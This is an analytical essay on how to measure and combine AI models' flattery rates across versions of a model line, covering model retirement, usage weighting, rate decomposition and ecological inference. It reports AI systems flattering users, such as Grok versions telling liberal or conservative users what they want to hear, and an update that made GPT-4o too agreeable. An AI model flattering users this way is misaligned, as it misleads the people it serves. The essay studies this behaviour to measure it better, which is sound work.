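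Chen and colleagues faced a similar difficulty with Arena's voters, who gained experience over time. Adjusting for how many votes each person had already cast reduced the rise within voters from 1.90 to 1.50 points a month.

### What retirement costs

Researchers often lose access to old versions of a model and then can't retest them. Timoneda compared two versions of xAI's chatbot Grok, running 250 conversations with Grok 3 in February 2026 and 250 with Grok 4.3 in July. In each conversation, a scripted user revealed their politics while talking about abortion, asked whether it should be legal, and then pressed twice for a direct answer. GPT-5.5 scored both sets from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases).

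With refusals counted as 5, Grok 3 averaged 5.10 and Grok 4.3 averaged 4.72. A longitudinal audit that reported only this average would have found little change. The separate results for each type of user are very different:

| User | Grok 3 took a position | Average position | Grok 4.3 took a position | Average position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly liberal | 23% | 9.24 | 29% | 4.41 |
| Moderately liberal | 29% | 5.05 | 15% | 5.05 |
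| Undecided | 0% | none | 7% | 3.30 |
| Moderately conservative | 13% | 1.90 | 33% | 3.58 |
| Strongly conservative | 1% | 0.00 | 16% | 0.83 |

When Grok 3 took a position, it mostly agreed with strongly liberal users and leaned towards the views of moderately conservative ones. Grok 4.3 no longer told strongly liberal users what they wanted to hear, but it still did so with strongly conservative ones. It also answered conservatives far more often than Grok 3 had. Moderately conservative users, however, got answers closer to the middle than before.

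Some of these averages rest on very few answers. Grok 3 took a position with strongly liberal users 34 times and with strongly conservative ones only twice. Researchers can't run more conversations to fill the gap because Grok 3 can no longer be queried. The comparison was possible only because Timoneda had used the same script in February and saved the results.

The saved conversations cover only abortion, so nobody can now find out whether Grok 3 behaved the same way on gun control or climate change. Timoneda always revealed the user's politics before asking Grok 3 the question, so the conversations don't show the model's default position. A better grader could still rescore the old replies, because the text survives.

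A provider that keeps a model's weights could in principle make such tests possible again. Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), quoted in Haggstrom's *On model weight preservation*, to keep the weights of all publicly released models, and of models in significant internal use from then on, for at least the lifetime of the company. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote at the time, in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, that this went beyond anything he had seen at other AI labs. Other companies may have made similar promises since.

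Preserved weights don't help researchers who can't send prompts to the model. Anthropic says it closes old models to the public because the cost of keeping them available grows roughly in line with their number. It made an exception for Claude Opus 3, which it retired on 5 January 2026. The Decoder reported in *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models* that paying users can still talk to it and researchers can request API access. Anthropic hasn't committed to doing the same for later models.

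A cheaper arrangement might be for companies to run old versions for researchers occasionally, say for one week a year. That would be enough time to test them on new prompts or add a missing comparison. Until companies do this, researchers have to run these tests before a version is retired. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice, which is enough time to run the old version on the new prompts and save every reply with its settings, if the prompts are ready.

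## How should several versions be combined into one figure?

Testers who have comparable rates for several versions still have to decide what to say about the line. Suppose they have run three versions on the same prompts. The newest flatters users in 10% of its replies, its predecessor in 20% and the oldest in 40%. The newest handles 70% of the line's traffic, its predecessor 25% and the oldest 5%. At least four figures could stand for the line:

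| Figure | Value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Newest version | 10% | What does a new user meet? |
| Usage-weighted mean | 14% | How often did users meet flattery? |
| Equal-weight mean | 23.3% | How does a typical release behave? |
| Worst version | 40% | What could happen to someone who may get any version? |

All four are correct, so a company could advertise 10% while a critic quotes 40% from the same test.

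A figure for the newest version describes what new users experience only if they get that version. When Anthropic released Opus 5, free users of Claude still got Sonnet 5 by default, so the Opus 5 figure was the wrong one to quote for them.

The equal-weight mean suits someone who studies how a developer's releases tend to turn out. It gives a version that hardly anyone used the same weight as the default on the free plan, and it counts a tier with five small updates five times.

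The figure for the worst version tends to be too high, because testers pick that version from noisy results. Suppose ten versions all have a true rate of 20%, and a tester draws 100 replies from each. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 26% on average, just by chance. Drawing a fresh set of replies from the apparent worst version gives a fairer estimate of its rate.

A usage-weighted mean can hide a version that matters a great deal to a few people. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. An update had made the model too agreeable in April 2025, and Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in Fortune that some of its remaining users strongly objected to losing it. If GPT-4o had flattered in 40% of its replies and everything else in 10%, the usage-weighted mean would have been 10.03%. But 0.1% of a hundred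 million users is 100,000 people, and people who make an effort to keep an agreeable model may be those most affected by flattery.

Sometimes readers need the rate for each version instead of a combined figure. A customer choosing a version needs them all, and so does anyone dealing with a behaviour that could do serious harm, because good behaviour in one version doesn't make up for a dangerous answer from another. An average is also useless when the same change affects versions in opposite directions. Parikh found that adding "right?" to a question made early Claude models agree more often and later ones less often, so the average effect could be close to zero and describe none of them. Most lines have at most a dozen or so versions in service, so their rates fit easily into a table.

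### Measuring usage

Usage can mean users, conversations or tokens, and the choice affects the result. Suppose the shares of 70%, 25% and 5% refer to users, but people on the oldest version use it heavily and account for 15% of conversations, while the newest version accounts for 60%. The average is then 14% when weighted by users and 17% when weighted by conversations.

The shares also go out of date quickly. *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) tracks many models' monthly traffic over a year. DeepSeek-V3-0324 and DeepSeek-R1 dominated at first but lost share, while Qwen3-32B and DeepSeek-V3.2 became prominent later and traffic spread over more models. A December average weighted by January's shares could therefore mostly reflect models that few people still use.

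Old versions stay in use for a while after a successor comes out, though. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found old and new versions of open models in the same set of requests. This may be because customers who have tested a version and tuned their prompts to it prefer to keep using it. The data cover a single period, so they can't show how long customers wait before they switch.

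The shares can also differ between groups of customers. According to OpenAI, Business, Enterprise and Edu customers kept GPT-4o in their custom chatbots until 3 April 2026, weeks after other ChatGPT users had lost it, and programmers could still reach it through the API. An average for all of ChatGPT in March would have been wrong for a company whose staff relied on those custom chatbots.

### The same prompts or each version's own?

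People send different tasks to different tiers. Suppose a small model and a flagship both flatter in 5% of replies about code and 30% of replies about personal matters. If 80% of the small model's traffic is about code, it flatters in 10% of its replies. If only 20% of the flagship's traffic is about code, it flatters in 25%. Anyone who compared the two on their own traffic would wrongly conclude that the flagship is much worse. On a common set of prompts, half of each kind, both flatter in 17.5% of replies.

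A common set of prompts is therefore the better basis for comparing versions. But it doesn't show how much flattery users received, which depends on what they asked. All three versions answered the testers' prompts, so the usage-weighted mean of 14% in the first table shows how often users would have been flattered if they had all sent prompts like those. Measuring how often they were actually flattered would require testing each version on a sample of its own traffic, which usually only the provider can do.

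A provider that doesn't want to share conversations could publish the mix of tasks each version receives. Outsiders could then measure each version's rate for each type of task, such as code or personal advice, and average those rates, weighted by the version's own mix. In the example this gives 10% and 25%, the correct figures for both models. Real tasks vary more within a category than those in the example, so the result would only be approximate.

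### Three Claude models with equal shares

Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, for example, draws on 309,815 conversations in which a user had asked Claude to do something subjective. The researchers sampled equally from Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and from the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai, for roughly 5,000 conversations per pair of model and language. According to The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian*, all the conversations came from two weeks in May 2026.

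Claude Sonnet 4.6 then labelled each reply with the values it expressed, such as encouragement or accuracy, from a list of 339. The researchers looked for values that tend to occur together and condensed them into four axes, one of which runs from deference to caution. The axes account for about 15% of the variation left after adjusting for the task, the topic and the values the user expressed.

The researchers reported each model's average position in standard deviations from the mean of all conversations. Sonnet 4.6 was 0.14 towards deference, Opus 4.6 was 0.09 towards deference and Opus 4.7 was 0.24 towards caution. These cancel out, apart from rounding, because each model supplied a third of the sample. "Opus 4.6 leans toward deference" therefore means it is more deferential than the equal-weight average of these three models.

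A sample that matched real traffic would have had a different mean. If 90% of the conversations had come from Sonnet 4.6 and 5% from each Opus model, the mean would have been about 0.12 further towards deference, and Opus 4.6 would have appeared slightly cautious. The gaps between the models would have stayed much the same, so they are safer to quote than each model's position relative to the mean.

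The same applies to languages. English makes up only a twentieth of the sample, though its share of real use is probably far larger, and Claude expresses the most caution in English. Averaging the three models would therefore not show what a typical user of Claude sees. The researchers wanted to compare models and languages, and equal samples suit that purpose because they make the estimates for each about equally precise.

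Anthropic's earlier study, *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025), used a very different mix of versions. It identified 3,307 values in conversations with Claude 3 and 3.5 models from one week in February 2025. AI News reported that most of the conversations were with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the results for "Claude" are mainly results for that version. Comparing the two studies to see how Claude's values had changed would mean comparing mostly one Sonnet model with an equal mix of a later Sonnet and two Opus models.

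The later study's adjustments compare the models on similar tasks, which brings the study closer to a comparison on common prompts. But adjusting for users' values may go too far. If a model that jokes gets users to joke back, treating the users' humour as a fixed feature of the conversation removes part of the real difference between models.

The differences are also small compared with the variation between conversations. If positions on the axis follow a bell curve, a random conversation with Sonnet 4.6 is more deferential than a random one with Opus 4.7 only about 61% of the time.

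### Splitting a change into behaviour and composition

A usage-weighted figure can change because the models behave differently or because people use a different mix of them. In 1955 the sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published a way to separate the two causes. She was interested in death rates, which can differ between two populations simply because one is older. *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa* (Oaxaca and Sierminska, 2025) sets out her formula and relates it to later methods in economics.

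Suppose a line has two tiers. Between January and December, the small tier's flattery rate rises from 30% to 34% and the flagship's from 10% to 14%, while the flagship's share of traffic grows from 20% to 80%. The line's rate is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 10% = 26% in January and 0.2 × 34% + 0.8 × 14% = 18% in December, a fall of 8 points even though both tiers flatter more.

Kitagawa's formula divides the change in the line-level figure B into two sums over the tiers:

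change in B = Σ (average share × change in rate) + Σ (average rate × change in share)

Each average is the mean of the January and December values. Both tiers average a 50% share, and both rates rise by 4 points, so behaviour contributes 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 4 = +4 points. The average rates are 32% for the small tier and 12% for the flagship. The small tier's share falls by 60 points and the flagship's rises by 60, so composition contributes 32 × (−0.6) + 12 × 0.6 = −12 points. The two contributions add up to the overall fall of 8 points.

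The calculation needs only the rates and shares, not individual replies. Oaxaca and Sierminska point out that this helps when data are confidential. A developer could use the calculation to explain a trend without releasing any conversations.

Using averages is a convention, and the choice matters when the tiers change by different amounts. If the small tier had gone from 30% to 40% while the flagship stayed at 10%, the line would have fallen from 26% to 16%. The change in behaviour contributes +8 points with January's shares but only +2 with December's, because far fewer people use the small tier by then. Kitagawa's averages give +5. Kitagawa also had a three-part version, which reports the overlap separately. Here the parts would be +8 for behaviour at the old shares, −12 for composition at the old rates and −6 for the two changes happening together. In the original example both rates rise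 equally, so the third part is zero and every convention gives +4 for behaviour and −12 for composition.

Expressing the parts as percentages makes little sense when they have opposite signs. In the original example, composition would account for 150% of the fall and behaviour for −50%. *Eleven-Year Trends in Stillbirth, Neonatal and Infant Mortality and Birthweight-Specific Risk*, which covers a maternity centre in Kazakhstan, had to withdraw such a percentage. Mortality there fell by 7.56 per 1,000 between 2015 and 2025. Lower mortality among babies of similar weight contributed −8.01, and a less favourable mix of birthweights contributed +0.45. An earlier statement had attributed about 95% of the improvement to lower mortality among babies of similar weight because it ignored the signs.

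The Kazakh data also show the risk of relying on two dates. When the researchers compared several early years with several late ones, the contribution of the birthweight mix changed from +0.45 to −0.91. A developer's traffic can also be unusual in a launch week, so it would be better to compare several weeks at each end of the period.

The formula can't show why the mix changed, either. Users may have moved to the flagship because it got cheaper, because the provider made it the default, or because they disliked being flattered. *The changing epidemiology of infection-associated mortality in Alzheimer’s disease*, which uses the method to compare deaths among women and men, notes that its decomposition is arithmetic and doesn't identify a mechanism.

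If the mix of tasks also changes, the calculation needs a third part. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates* gives formulas for any number of factors and populations. It also warns against confusing decomposition with regression. Race may help predict who is poor, yet contribute little to a change in the poverty rate if the racial mix has hardly changed. Likewise, tier may be a strong predictor of flattery, but the tier mix can't explain a trend if it stayed the same.

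### Tiers that last and versions that don't

The example treats each tier as one thing that changed its behaviour. If the weights are fixed, what really happened is that each tier got a new version. With the four versions as the units, the same data look like this:

| Version | Flattery rate | Share in January | Share in December | Effect on the line's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old small model | 30% | 80% | 0% | −24.0 points |
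| New small model | 34% | 0% | 20% | +6.8 points |
| Old flagship | 10% | 20% | 0% | −2.0 points |
| New flagship | 14% | 0% | 80% | +11.2 points |

The effects add up to −8 points. None of the four versions changed in behaviour, so the whole fall is due to replacement.

Each new version flatters 4 points more than the one it replaced, so customers who stayed in the same tier got more flattery. The line's rate still fell, because users moving from the small tier to the flagship lowered it by 12 points, while the new versions raised it by 4. Both decompositions are correct, but readers could easily take "replacement explains the whole fall" to mean that the new versions flatter less.

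The analysis by tier is more useful to such customers and to anyone judging the developer's latest training. The analysis by version is better for detecting changes behind a fixed name. If a version's own rate moves between January and December, the part due to behaviour is no longer zero, and somebody should check the settings, the grader and whether the provider kept its promise to keep the weights fixed.

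### Generations of people

Sociologists who study public opinion also deal with populations whose members enter and leave. A country can become more tolerant because people change their minds or because tolerant young people replace less tolerant old ones. In 1989, Glen Firebaugh proposed a simple way to separate these two causes using repeated surveys of different people. His regression predicts an attitude from year of birth and survey year. The survey-year coefficient times the length of the period gives the change within generations. The birth-year coefficient times the change in the average year of birth gives the effect of replacement.

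Kranjac and Wagmiller (2021), in *Attitudinal Change, Cohort Replacement, and the Liberalization of Attitudes about Same-sex Relationships*, applied the method to almost 40,000 answers from American surveys. Between 1973 and 1991, the share of people who saw nothing wrong with same-sex relationships rose by only 3.5 points. Replacement added an estimated 4.8 points, but change within generations took away 4.6, so the small overall rise combined two larger changes in opposite directions. From 2002 to 2018, both raised the share, replacement by an estimated 8.2 points and change within generations by 21.0.

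The estimates for the first period add up to 0.2 points, not 3.5. This can happen because they come from fitted straight lines, which needn't pass through the actual survey results at either end, whereas Kitagawa's parts always add up exactly.

For models, the release date can take the place of the year of birth. If the regression finds that flattery rises by 4 points per year of release date, and the traffic-weighted average release date moves forward by nine months, replacement adds 3 points to the line's rate. The test-date coefficient gives the change within versions. With fixed weights and settings, it should be close to zero, so a clearly nonzero value suggests a measurement problem or a hidden update. As with people, the method can't separate the effects of age from those of release date and test date.

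The comparison with generations fails in several ways. A birth cohort contains millions of people, and its average attitude usually differs little from the previous cohort's. A model line may have ten versions, and one release can reverse the change made by the one before. This happened to Qwen's TruthfulQA score in the audit by Fan and colleagues, and a straight line through those releases would describe neither change.

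A generation of people dies out over decades, but a provider can remove several models in a day. According to *When the Model Retires* (2026), OpenAI set the same shutdown date, 23 October 2026, for six models, including GPT-4 and o1. Replacing models can therefore make a line's rate jump suddenly, whereas a sudden jump in public opinion would normally suggest that people had changed their minds.

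Finally, users can change versions whenever the provider lets them, whereas people can't change their year of birth. Some users may leave a version because of the behaviour that the testers are measuring, and a provider may withdraw a version because it behaves badly. If a line improves this way, the change still counts as replacement in the arithmetic, even though the behaviour caused it.

### The same basket of models

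Statistical offices face a similar problem with prices. To avoid counting quality improvements as price rises, they use the matched-models method, which follows the price of the same item from month to month. The IMF's *Temporarily and Permanently Missing Prices and Quality Change*, a draft chapter for a manual on consumer prices, warns that a matched sample becomes less representative over time, because price collectors keep recording items that few people buy and don't add popular new ones until an old item disappears.

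*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) compares three measures of AI prices from January 2025 to July 2026. In a matched index, which compares each model only with itself, the price per token fell by about 7% a year. Adjusted for capability, it fell by about 40% a year (95% interval 10% to 59%). The average price of the models on sale rose by about 7% a year. Half of the total adjusted fall came in February and September 2025, when important new models came out. New models offered more capability for a similar price, and the matched index leaves out that improvement.

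A matched index, which follows the same versions over time, would leave out even more for behaviour than for prices. A provider can cut the price of an existing model, but a version with fixed weights and settings should keep flattering at the same rate. The index would therefore stay flat whatever the new releases did. Like frozen references, it would be a useful check on the graders and prompts, but it couldn't show whether the line was changing.

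One of the most common ways to bring a new item into a price index is to link it to the old one through a month when both are on sale. Statisticians can treat the difference in price that month as an estimate of the difference in quality, and remove it. This kind of linking makes sense when the prompts change, but when the model changes it removes the result that users want to know. For example, if an old version flatters in 30% of replies and a new one in 34%, the tester would subtract the 4 points as a difference between the products.

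Zhu adjusted for capability with a hedonic index, a regression that compared prices at the same estimated level of capability. A similar regression could show whether models flatter less than equally capable models did last year. That might help separate the effects of better training from those of greater capability.

But the answer would depend on how the capability scale was built. Zhu's main estimate was that the logarithm of the price fell by 0.51 a year. Removing six benchmarks that models might have seen in training hardly changed the ranking of the models (the correlation was 0.998), yet it reduced the estimated yearly fall by 0.40 and 0.51 under two of the three ways of handling measurement error. Under the third, which produced the main estimate, the removal made a smaller and much less certain difference. A study of behaviour that relied on such a scale would have to check more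 than whether the ranking was stable.

### What to publish with the figure

A figure for the whole line should come with the versions it covers, their shares, the prompts, the dates and the settings. For the example at the start, that could read: "From 1 to 14 November 2026, versions A, B and C flattered the user in 10%, 20% and 40% of replies to the same 500 prompts, at default settings through the developer's API. Weighted by their shares of conversations in those two weeks (70%, 25% and 5%), the average is 14%." The prompts, the grader's instructions and the number of replies can go in an appendix.

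Each version needs an exact identifier, and open models also need the name of the host, because the same model can behave differently on different hosts. *Economic Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), for example, lists each model's full identifier and provider, dates the experiments to June 2025 and states that they used default sampling settings. It also reports that most models could write up to 100,000 tokens, but Llama 3.3 70B was limited to 5,000 because it otherwise repeated itself endlessly on some questions. If an average included Llama without this detail, readers would not know that the models were tested under different limits.

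Testers should explain where the traffic shares come from, what they count and which dates they cover, because errors in the shares can matter more than errors in the rates. With 1,000 independent replies from each version, the standard error of the 14% average is about 0.7 points. If the oldest version had 10% of the traffic instead of 5%, and the newest had 5 points less, the average would be 15.5%, which is higher by about twice the standard error.

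Outsiders often don't know each version's share of the traffic, but they can publish the separate rates and calculate a range for the usage-weighted mean. If they know only that the newest version handles at least half of the traffic, the mean must lie between 10% and 25%.

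## What does a line's average say about a single version?

People often look up a figure for a whole line because they want to know about one version. A hospital choosing a chatbot may find only a flattery rate for "Claude", and a historian may have only a developer's monthly totals for models that no longer run. In statistics, ecological inference means using figures for a group to learn about its members. ("Ecological" data describe an environment, such as a district, rather than the people in it.) The ecological fallacy is assuming, without further evidence, that what is true of the group is true of its members.

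A court in Washington State dealt with this fallacy in 2005, in a challenge to the result of a close election for governor. Some people had voted illegally, and because the ballot was secret, nobody knew whom they had voted for. The challengers argued that the illegal votes in each precinct would have split the same way as all the votes there. The judge rejected this argument, which an expert witness had compared to working out the batting average of the baseball star Ichiro Suzuki from the average of his whole team.

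The inference can even get the direction wrong. *The Role of Confounders and Linearity in Ecological Inference* (Kuriwaki and McCartan, 2026) gives the example of George Wallace, who ran for US president in 1968 as a segregationist. Only 0.3% of Black voters in a survey of the former Confederate states reported voting for him. His support came from white voters, and it was strongest where they had many Black neighbours. In North Carolina he therefore did best in counties with large Black populations, which could wrongly suggest that Black voters liked him. Such reversals have been well known since W. S. Robinson wrote about them in 1950.

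### What the arithmetic rules out

An average does exclude some possibilities. Suppose a line flattered users in 18% of its replies last month, and one version, V, wrote 30% of those replies. If V's rate is b and the rate of all the other versions together is r, then

0.3b + 0.7r = 18%.

One equation can't determine two unknowns, but this one limits V's rate, b, to between 0% and 60%. The rate is highest if the other versions never flatter, because V then wrote all 18 flattering replies, and 18/30 is 60%. It is 0% if the other versions wrote all 18, which would make their rate about 26%.

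If V wrote 90% of the replies, the average narrows V's rate to between 8.9% and 20%. The other versions wrote only 10% of the replies, so they can account for at most 10 of the 18 percentage points. V must account for between 8 and 18 points, so its rate is between 8/90 and 18/90.

For a line-level rate B and a version with a share s of the traffic, the general formula is

max(0, (B − (1 − s)) / s) ≤ b ≤ min(1, B / s).

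These are the Duncan-Davis bounds, named after the two sociologists who published them in 1953. They hold as long as the total and the share are correct. They are narrow if the version has most of the traffic, or if the behaviour is very rare across the line. For example, if 0.1% of a line's replies are harmful, a version with 30% of the traffic can have a rate of at most about 0.33%.

The bounds are least useful for a version that has just come out. If V has 5% of the traffic and the line flatters in 18% of replies, V could flatter in all of its replies or none of them.

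### Learning from changes in traffic

Several months of totals seem to offer a way out. Suppose V gains users while the line's flattery rate falls:

| Period | V's share of traffic | Line's rate | Bounds on V's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 26% | 0% to 100% |
| 2 | 50% | 20% | 0% to 40% |
| 3 | 80% | 14% | 0% to 17.5% |

In 1953 the statistician Leo Goodman described a method for data like these, now known as Goodman's regression. It fits a straight line to the totals and extends it to the points where V has all the traffic and where it has none. Here, the model line's rate falls by 6 points whenever V's share rises by 30 points. The rate would therefore be 10% if V had all the traffic, which is the estimate for V, and 30% if V had none, which is the estimate for the other versions. These two rates reproduce all three totals exactly.

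But other rates would give the same totals. V and the other versions might both have flattered in 26% of replies in the first period, 20% in the second and 14% in the third, perhaps because users gradually asked for less personal advice and more code. In that case, V would be no better than the rest of the line.

This alternative, called the neighbourhood model, assumes that all groups in the same place have the same rate. It goes back to *Ecological regression and voting rights* by Freedman, Klein and colleagues (1990). The political scientist Gary King says their main aim was to destroy confidence in Goodman's regression, and his own book shows that the two models can fit the same data equally well.

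Goodman's regression assumes that V's rate and the rate of the other versions are constant, or at least unrelated to V's share of the traffic. If both rates instead fall as V's share rises, the regression wrongly attributes the whole improvement to V. Goodman warned against using the method when its assumption doesn't hold.

Many people have used it anyway, sometimes with impossible results. King (1997), in *A Solution to the Ecological Inference Problem*, describes a 1994 court case about electoral districts in Ohio, in which he consulted for the state. An expert witness for the other side used a version of Goodman's regression to estimate what percentage of Black voters had supported Black Democratic candidates. The estimate for one district was 109.63%, and 13 of the 23 estimates were above 100%.

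Model testers have an advantage over people who study elections because a version's weights are fixed. On the same prompts and settings, V's rate should be the same in all three periods, so it has to satisfy all three sets of bounds. Without any regression, this puts the rate between 0% and 17.5%.

The weights don't hold the rate of "the other versions" constant, though, because the makeup of that group changes. If V flatters in 15% of replies throughout, the rate of the others must have fallen from 29% to 25% and then to 10%, perhaps because the most flattering old version lost its users. In the last period V would then flatter more often than the others, although Goodman's regression estimates its rate at a third of theirs. If the totals come from real conversations, V's own rate can also change with what people ask.

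### King's method and the condition behind it

King's own method combines Goodman's regression with the Duncan-Davis bounds. Each total allows only certain pairs of rates. In the second period, for example, V could be at 10% and the others at 30%, or both could be at 20%. On a graph with one rate on each axis, the allowed pairs form a straight line.

King assumes that the true pairs from all the periods (precincts, in his work) cluster around a common centre, following a two-dimensional bell curve cut off at 0% and 100%. He finds the curve that best fits all the totals, then uses it to judge which points on each precinct's line are most likely. This produces an estimate for every precinct, with a measure of its uncertainty, and never an impossible one like 109.63%. The method needs far more than three periods, and King's examples use hundreds or thousands of areas.

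King argues that his method usually gives accurate answers even when the groups' rates are related to their shares. Kuriwaki and McCartan are less optimistic, pointing out that King's basic model uses the same bell curve whatever a group's share, so it relies on the same assumption as Goodman's. The bounds reduce the errors this assumption causes, but the model still depends on it.

Their reassessment states a weaker condition, called coarsening at random, that is enough to estimate the groups' average rates. Among areas that are alike in measured respects, such as income, a group's expected rate must not depend on the group's size there or the area's population. For a model line, this means that among months with the same mix of tasks and the same settings, the rates of V and the other versions must be unrelated to V's share and to total traffic. The totals can't confirm that this condition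 holds, but an estimate outside the bounds is a sign that it probably doesn't.

Kuriwaki and McCartan tested several methods on records of 5.1 million registered voters in North Carolina, where the correct answer is known. In reality, 73.8% of Black voters and 19.5% of white voters were registered as Democrats, a gap of 54 points. King's method, using only precinct totals, estimated the gap at 72 points. All the methods overestimated it, partly because Black voters in mostly Black areas are more likely to be Democrats than Black voters elsewhere. Adjusting for income, education, age and how urban an area is reduced the error by 6 points.

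Similar adjustments would be difficult for a model line. North Carolina has 2,465 precincts, but a line may have a dozen months of totals, and the new version's share mostly rises over that time. Anything else that changed steadily over the same months, such as the mix of tasks, would be almost impossible to separate from the change in share.

### Assuming only a direction

A compromise between the wide bounds and a single risky estimate is to assume that two differences run in the same direction, without assuming how large they are. Elzayn, Goldin and colleagues (2025) do this in *Monotone Ecological Inference*, where they use county-level data to compare Covid-19 vaccination among Republicans and Democrats. They assume that if Republicans are less likely to be vaccinated than Democrats in the same county, people of either party are also less likely to be vaccinated in counties with more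 Republicans. Local rules and social pressure make this plausible.

The resulting vaccination rates were 61% to 81% for Democrats and 33% to 56% for Republicans. The range for the difference between the parties was about 67% narrower than with the bounds alone, and it excluded zero.

In the example with three periods, the equivalent assumption is that V flatters less than the other versions in the same period, and that every version flatters less when V's share is large. (Reversing both differences would also be enough, but these totals rule that out.) If this assumption holds and each period had the same amount of traffic, V's average rate over the three periods is between 4.8 and 20 points below that of the other versions. The 4.8 comes from the neighbourhood model, which gives all versions the same rate within each period. V would still average 17.6% and the others 22.4%, because V wrote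 more of its replies in the later periods, when rates were low. The 20 is Goodman's figure. The bounds alone would allow V to be anywhere from 40 points below the others to 32 points above them.

The assumption could be wrong. For example, V might flatter less than its rivals, but the people who arrived as it spread might have asked for more personal advice, which made every version flatter more. The true difference would then be larger than 20 points. Elzayn and colleagues checked the directions using records of about a million people, who didn't need to be representative of the whole country for this check. A tester could do something similar with a small sample of conversations.

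### A version that nobody has tested

So far V had at least contributed to the average. Often people want to know about a version that didn't, because it has only just come out. Suppose testers have measured four versions of a line precisely and found flattery rates of 8%, 12%, 20% and 24%. The mean is 16%, but a fifth version could easily be some way from it. A prediction interval gives a range for the next version:

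mean ± t × s × √(1 + 1/n).

Here, n is the number of versions and s is the standard deviation of their rates, 7.3 points. The multiplier t allows for estimating the spread from so few versions, and is 3.18 for a 95% interval with four versions. The result is 16% plus or minus 26 points, or about 0% to 42%, since a rate can't be negative.

The prediction interval is much wider than the confidence interval for the mean, which runs from about 4% to 28% and estimates where the average of many such versions would lie. Reports often give only the confidence interval, and readers may mistake it for the range in which the next version will fall. More replies from each of the four versions would hardly narrow the prediction interval, because the uncertainty comes from having only four versions. With nine versions and the same spread, it would shrink to about 0% to 34%.

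The formula assumes that the new version comes from the same bell curve as the old ones, so it ignores any trend. If the four rates are listed in order of release, they rise by 5.6 points per version. Continuing that trend gives 30% for the fifth version, with a prediction interval of 21% to 39%. Four versions are too few to tell whether the trend is real, so the narrower interval may give false confidence.

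A new version can score outside the range predicted from earlier versions. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) compares the grades that models and human judges gave passages of text for relevance to a search query, on a scale from 0 to 3. Under EXAM, a procedure in which the model rates how well a passage answers a list of questions, Qwen1.5, Qwen2 and Qwen2.5 matched the human grade in 39.9%, 39.8% and 47.9% of cases from a 2019 collection. These three results give a prediction interval of about 20% to 66% for the next version. That version, Qwen3, matched the human grade in 15.2% of cases.

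Qwen3.5 then scored 56.4%, the best result of the five. Qwen3 did less badly with UMBRELA, a simpler prompt that asks directly for a grade, scoring 42.8%. Even a very wide interval can therefore miss the next version's score, and it doesn't show how that version would do with a different prompt.

### Combining a small test with the line's record

A tester who has a few replies from the new version can combine them with what is known about the line. Suppose V flatters in 5 of 50 replies, or 10%, while earlier versions averaged 20% with a standard deviation of 5 points between versions. The 10% may be partly luck. Partial pooling moves it towards the line's mean, by an amount that depends on how noisy the test is:

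estimate = w × V's own result + (1 − w) × line's mean

w = variance between versions / (variance between versions + sampling variance).

The variance between versions is 5², or 25. With 50 replies and a rate of 10%, the standard error is 4.2 points, so the sampling variance is 18. This makes w 25/(25 + 18), or 0.58, and the estimate is 0.58 × 10% + 0.42 × 20%, or about 14.2%. With 500 replies and the same 10% rate, the estimate would be 10.7%, because a larger test has less sampling error and the line's average therefore gets less weight.

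This formula fails if V never flatters in the test, because it sets the sampling variance to zero and gives V's result full weight. One remedy is to treat the line's record as 63 earlier replies with a flattery rate of 20%, which has the same mean and spread, and add V's replies to them. The estimated rate for V is then 15.6% if it flatters in 5 of 50 replies, and 11.2% if it flatters in none.

King's estimates for single precincts also start from an overall estimate and adjust it by part of each precinct's deviation. Unlike King's method, partial pooling uses direct observations of the version, so the estimate improves as the tester collects more of them.

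Partial pooling reduces errors on average if the new version resembles its predecessors, but it is misleading when the version is an exception. If someone had tested Qwen3 on only 50 cases with EXAM and it had matched the human grade in 8, the raw result of 16% would have been close to its actual score. Pooling that result with the three earlier versions would have given about 31%, twice the actual score.

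A simple check would have caught this. If Qwen3 belonged with its predecessors, its raw result should differ from their mean by about 7 points, given the spread between versions and the noise in 50 cases. The actual difference is nearly four times that, so the tester should report the new version separately and test it further. In the flattery example, the 10-point difference is only about 1.5 times the expected size, which is no reason to stop pooling.

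The spread between versions is also uncertain when only a few versions have been measured. If it is 10 points rather than 5, the estimate for V falls from 14.2% to 11.5%. In the audit by Fan and colleagues, test scores moved by an average of 8 points from one version to the next, so a spread of 5 points may often be too small. Pooling is especially risky for dangerous behaviour. A few harmful replies from a new version should prompt a larger test, however good the line's record is.

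### Single answers

Even an accurate rate for a version doesn't show which of its answers are right. When a company replaces one version with another, it may care less about the overall score than about whether the cases that used to work still do. Comparing the two versions' scores can't settle this, because different sets of right answers can produce the same score, just as different version rates can produce the same average for a line.

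Yu and colleagues compared individual judgements by GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Mini. With UMBRELA, GPT-4o Mini matched the human grade in 55.8% of cases from 2019 and 60.3% from 2020, while GPT-5 Mini matched it in 35.6% and 38.7%. GPT-4o Mini was right and GPT-5 Mini wrong in 28.0% of cases, but from the totals alone that share could have been anywhere from about 21% to 58%.

Yu and colleagues describe the 28% figure as the share of the older model's correct judgements that were lost, but it must be a share of all cases. Losing 28% of the correct judgements would have lowered the score by at most 17 points, but the score fell by 20 to 22. GPT-5 Mini therefore got wrong about half of the cases that its predecessor had got right.

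Some correct judgements were also lost when the total score improved. Llama 3.1 scored 13 to 17 points higher than Llama 3 with the same prompt, but 6.7% of all cases changed from right to wrong. These were more than a quarter of the cases Llama 3 had judged correctly, so a company that had checked its system on those cases would have seen many of them fail after the update.

Small updates were less disruptive. With UMBRELA, 2.3% of cases went from right to wrong between Gemini 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash. Some of these changes may be noise. Each Gemini Flash model's total varied by less than 0.1 points across three runs, but individual judgements could have changed in both directions and cancelled out.

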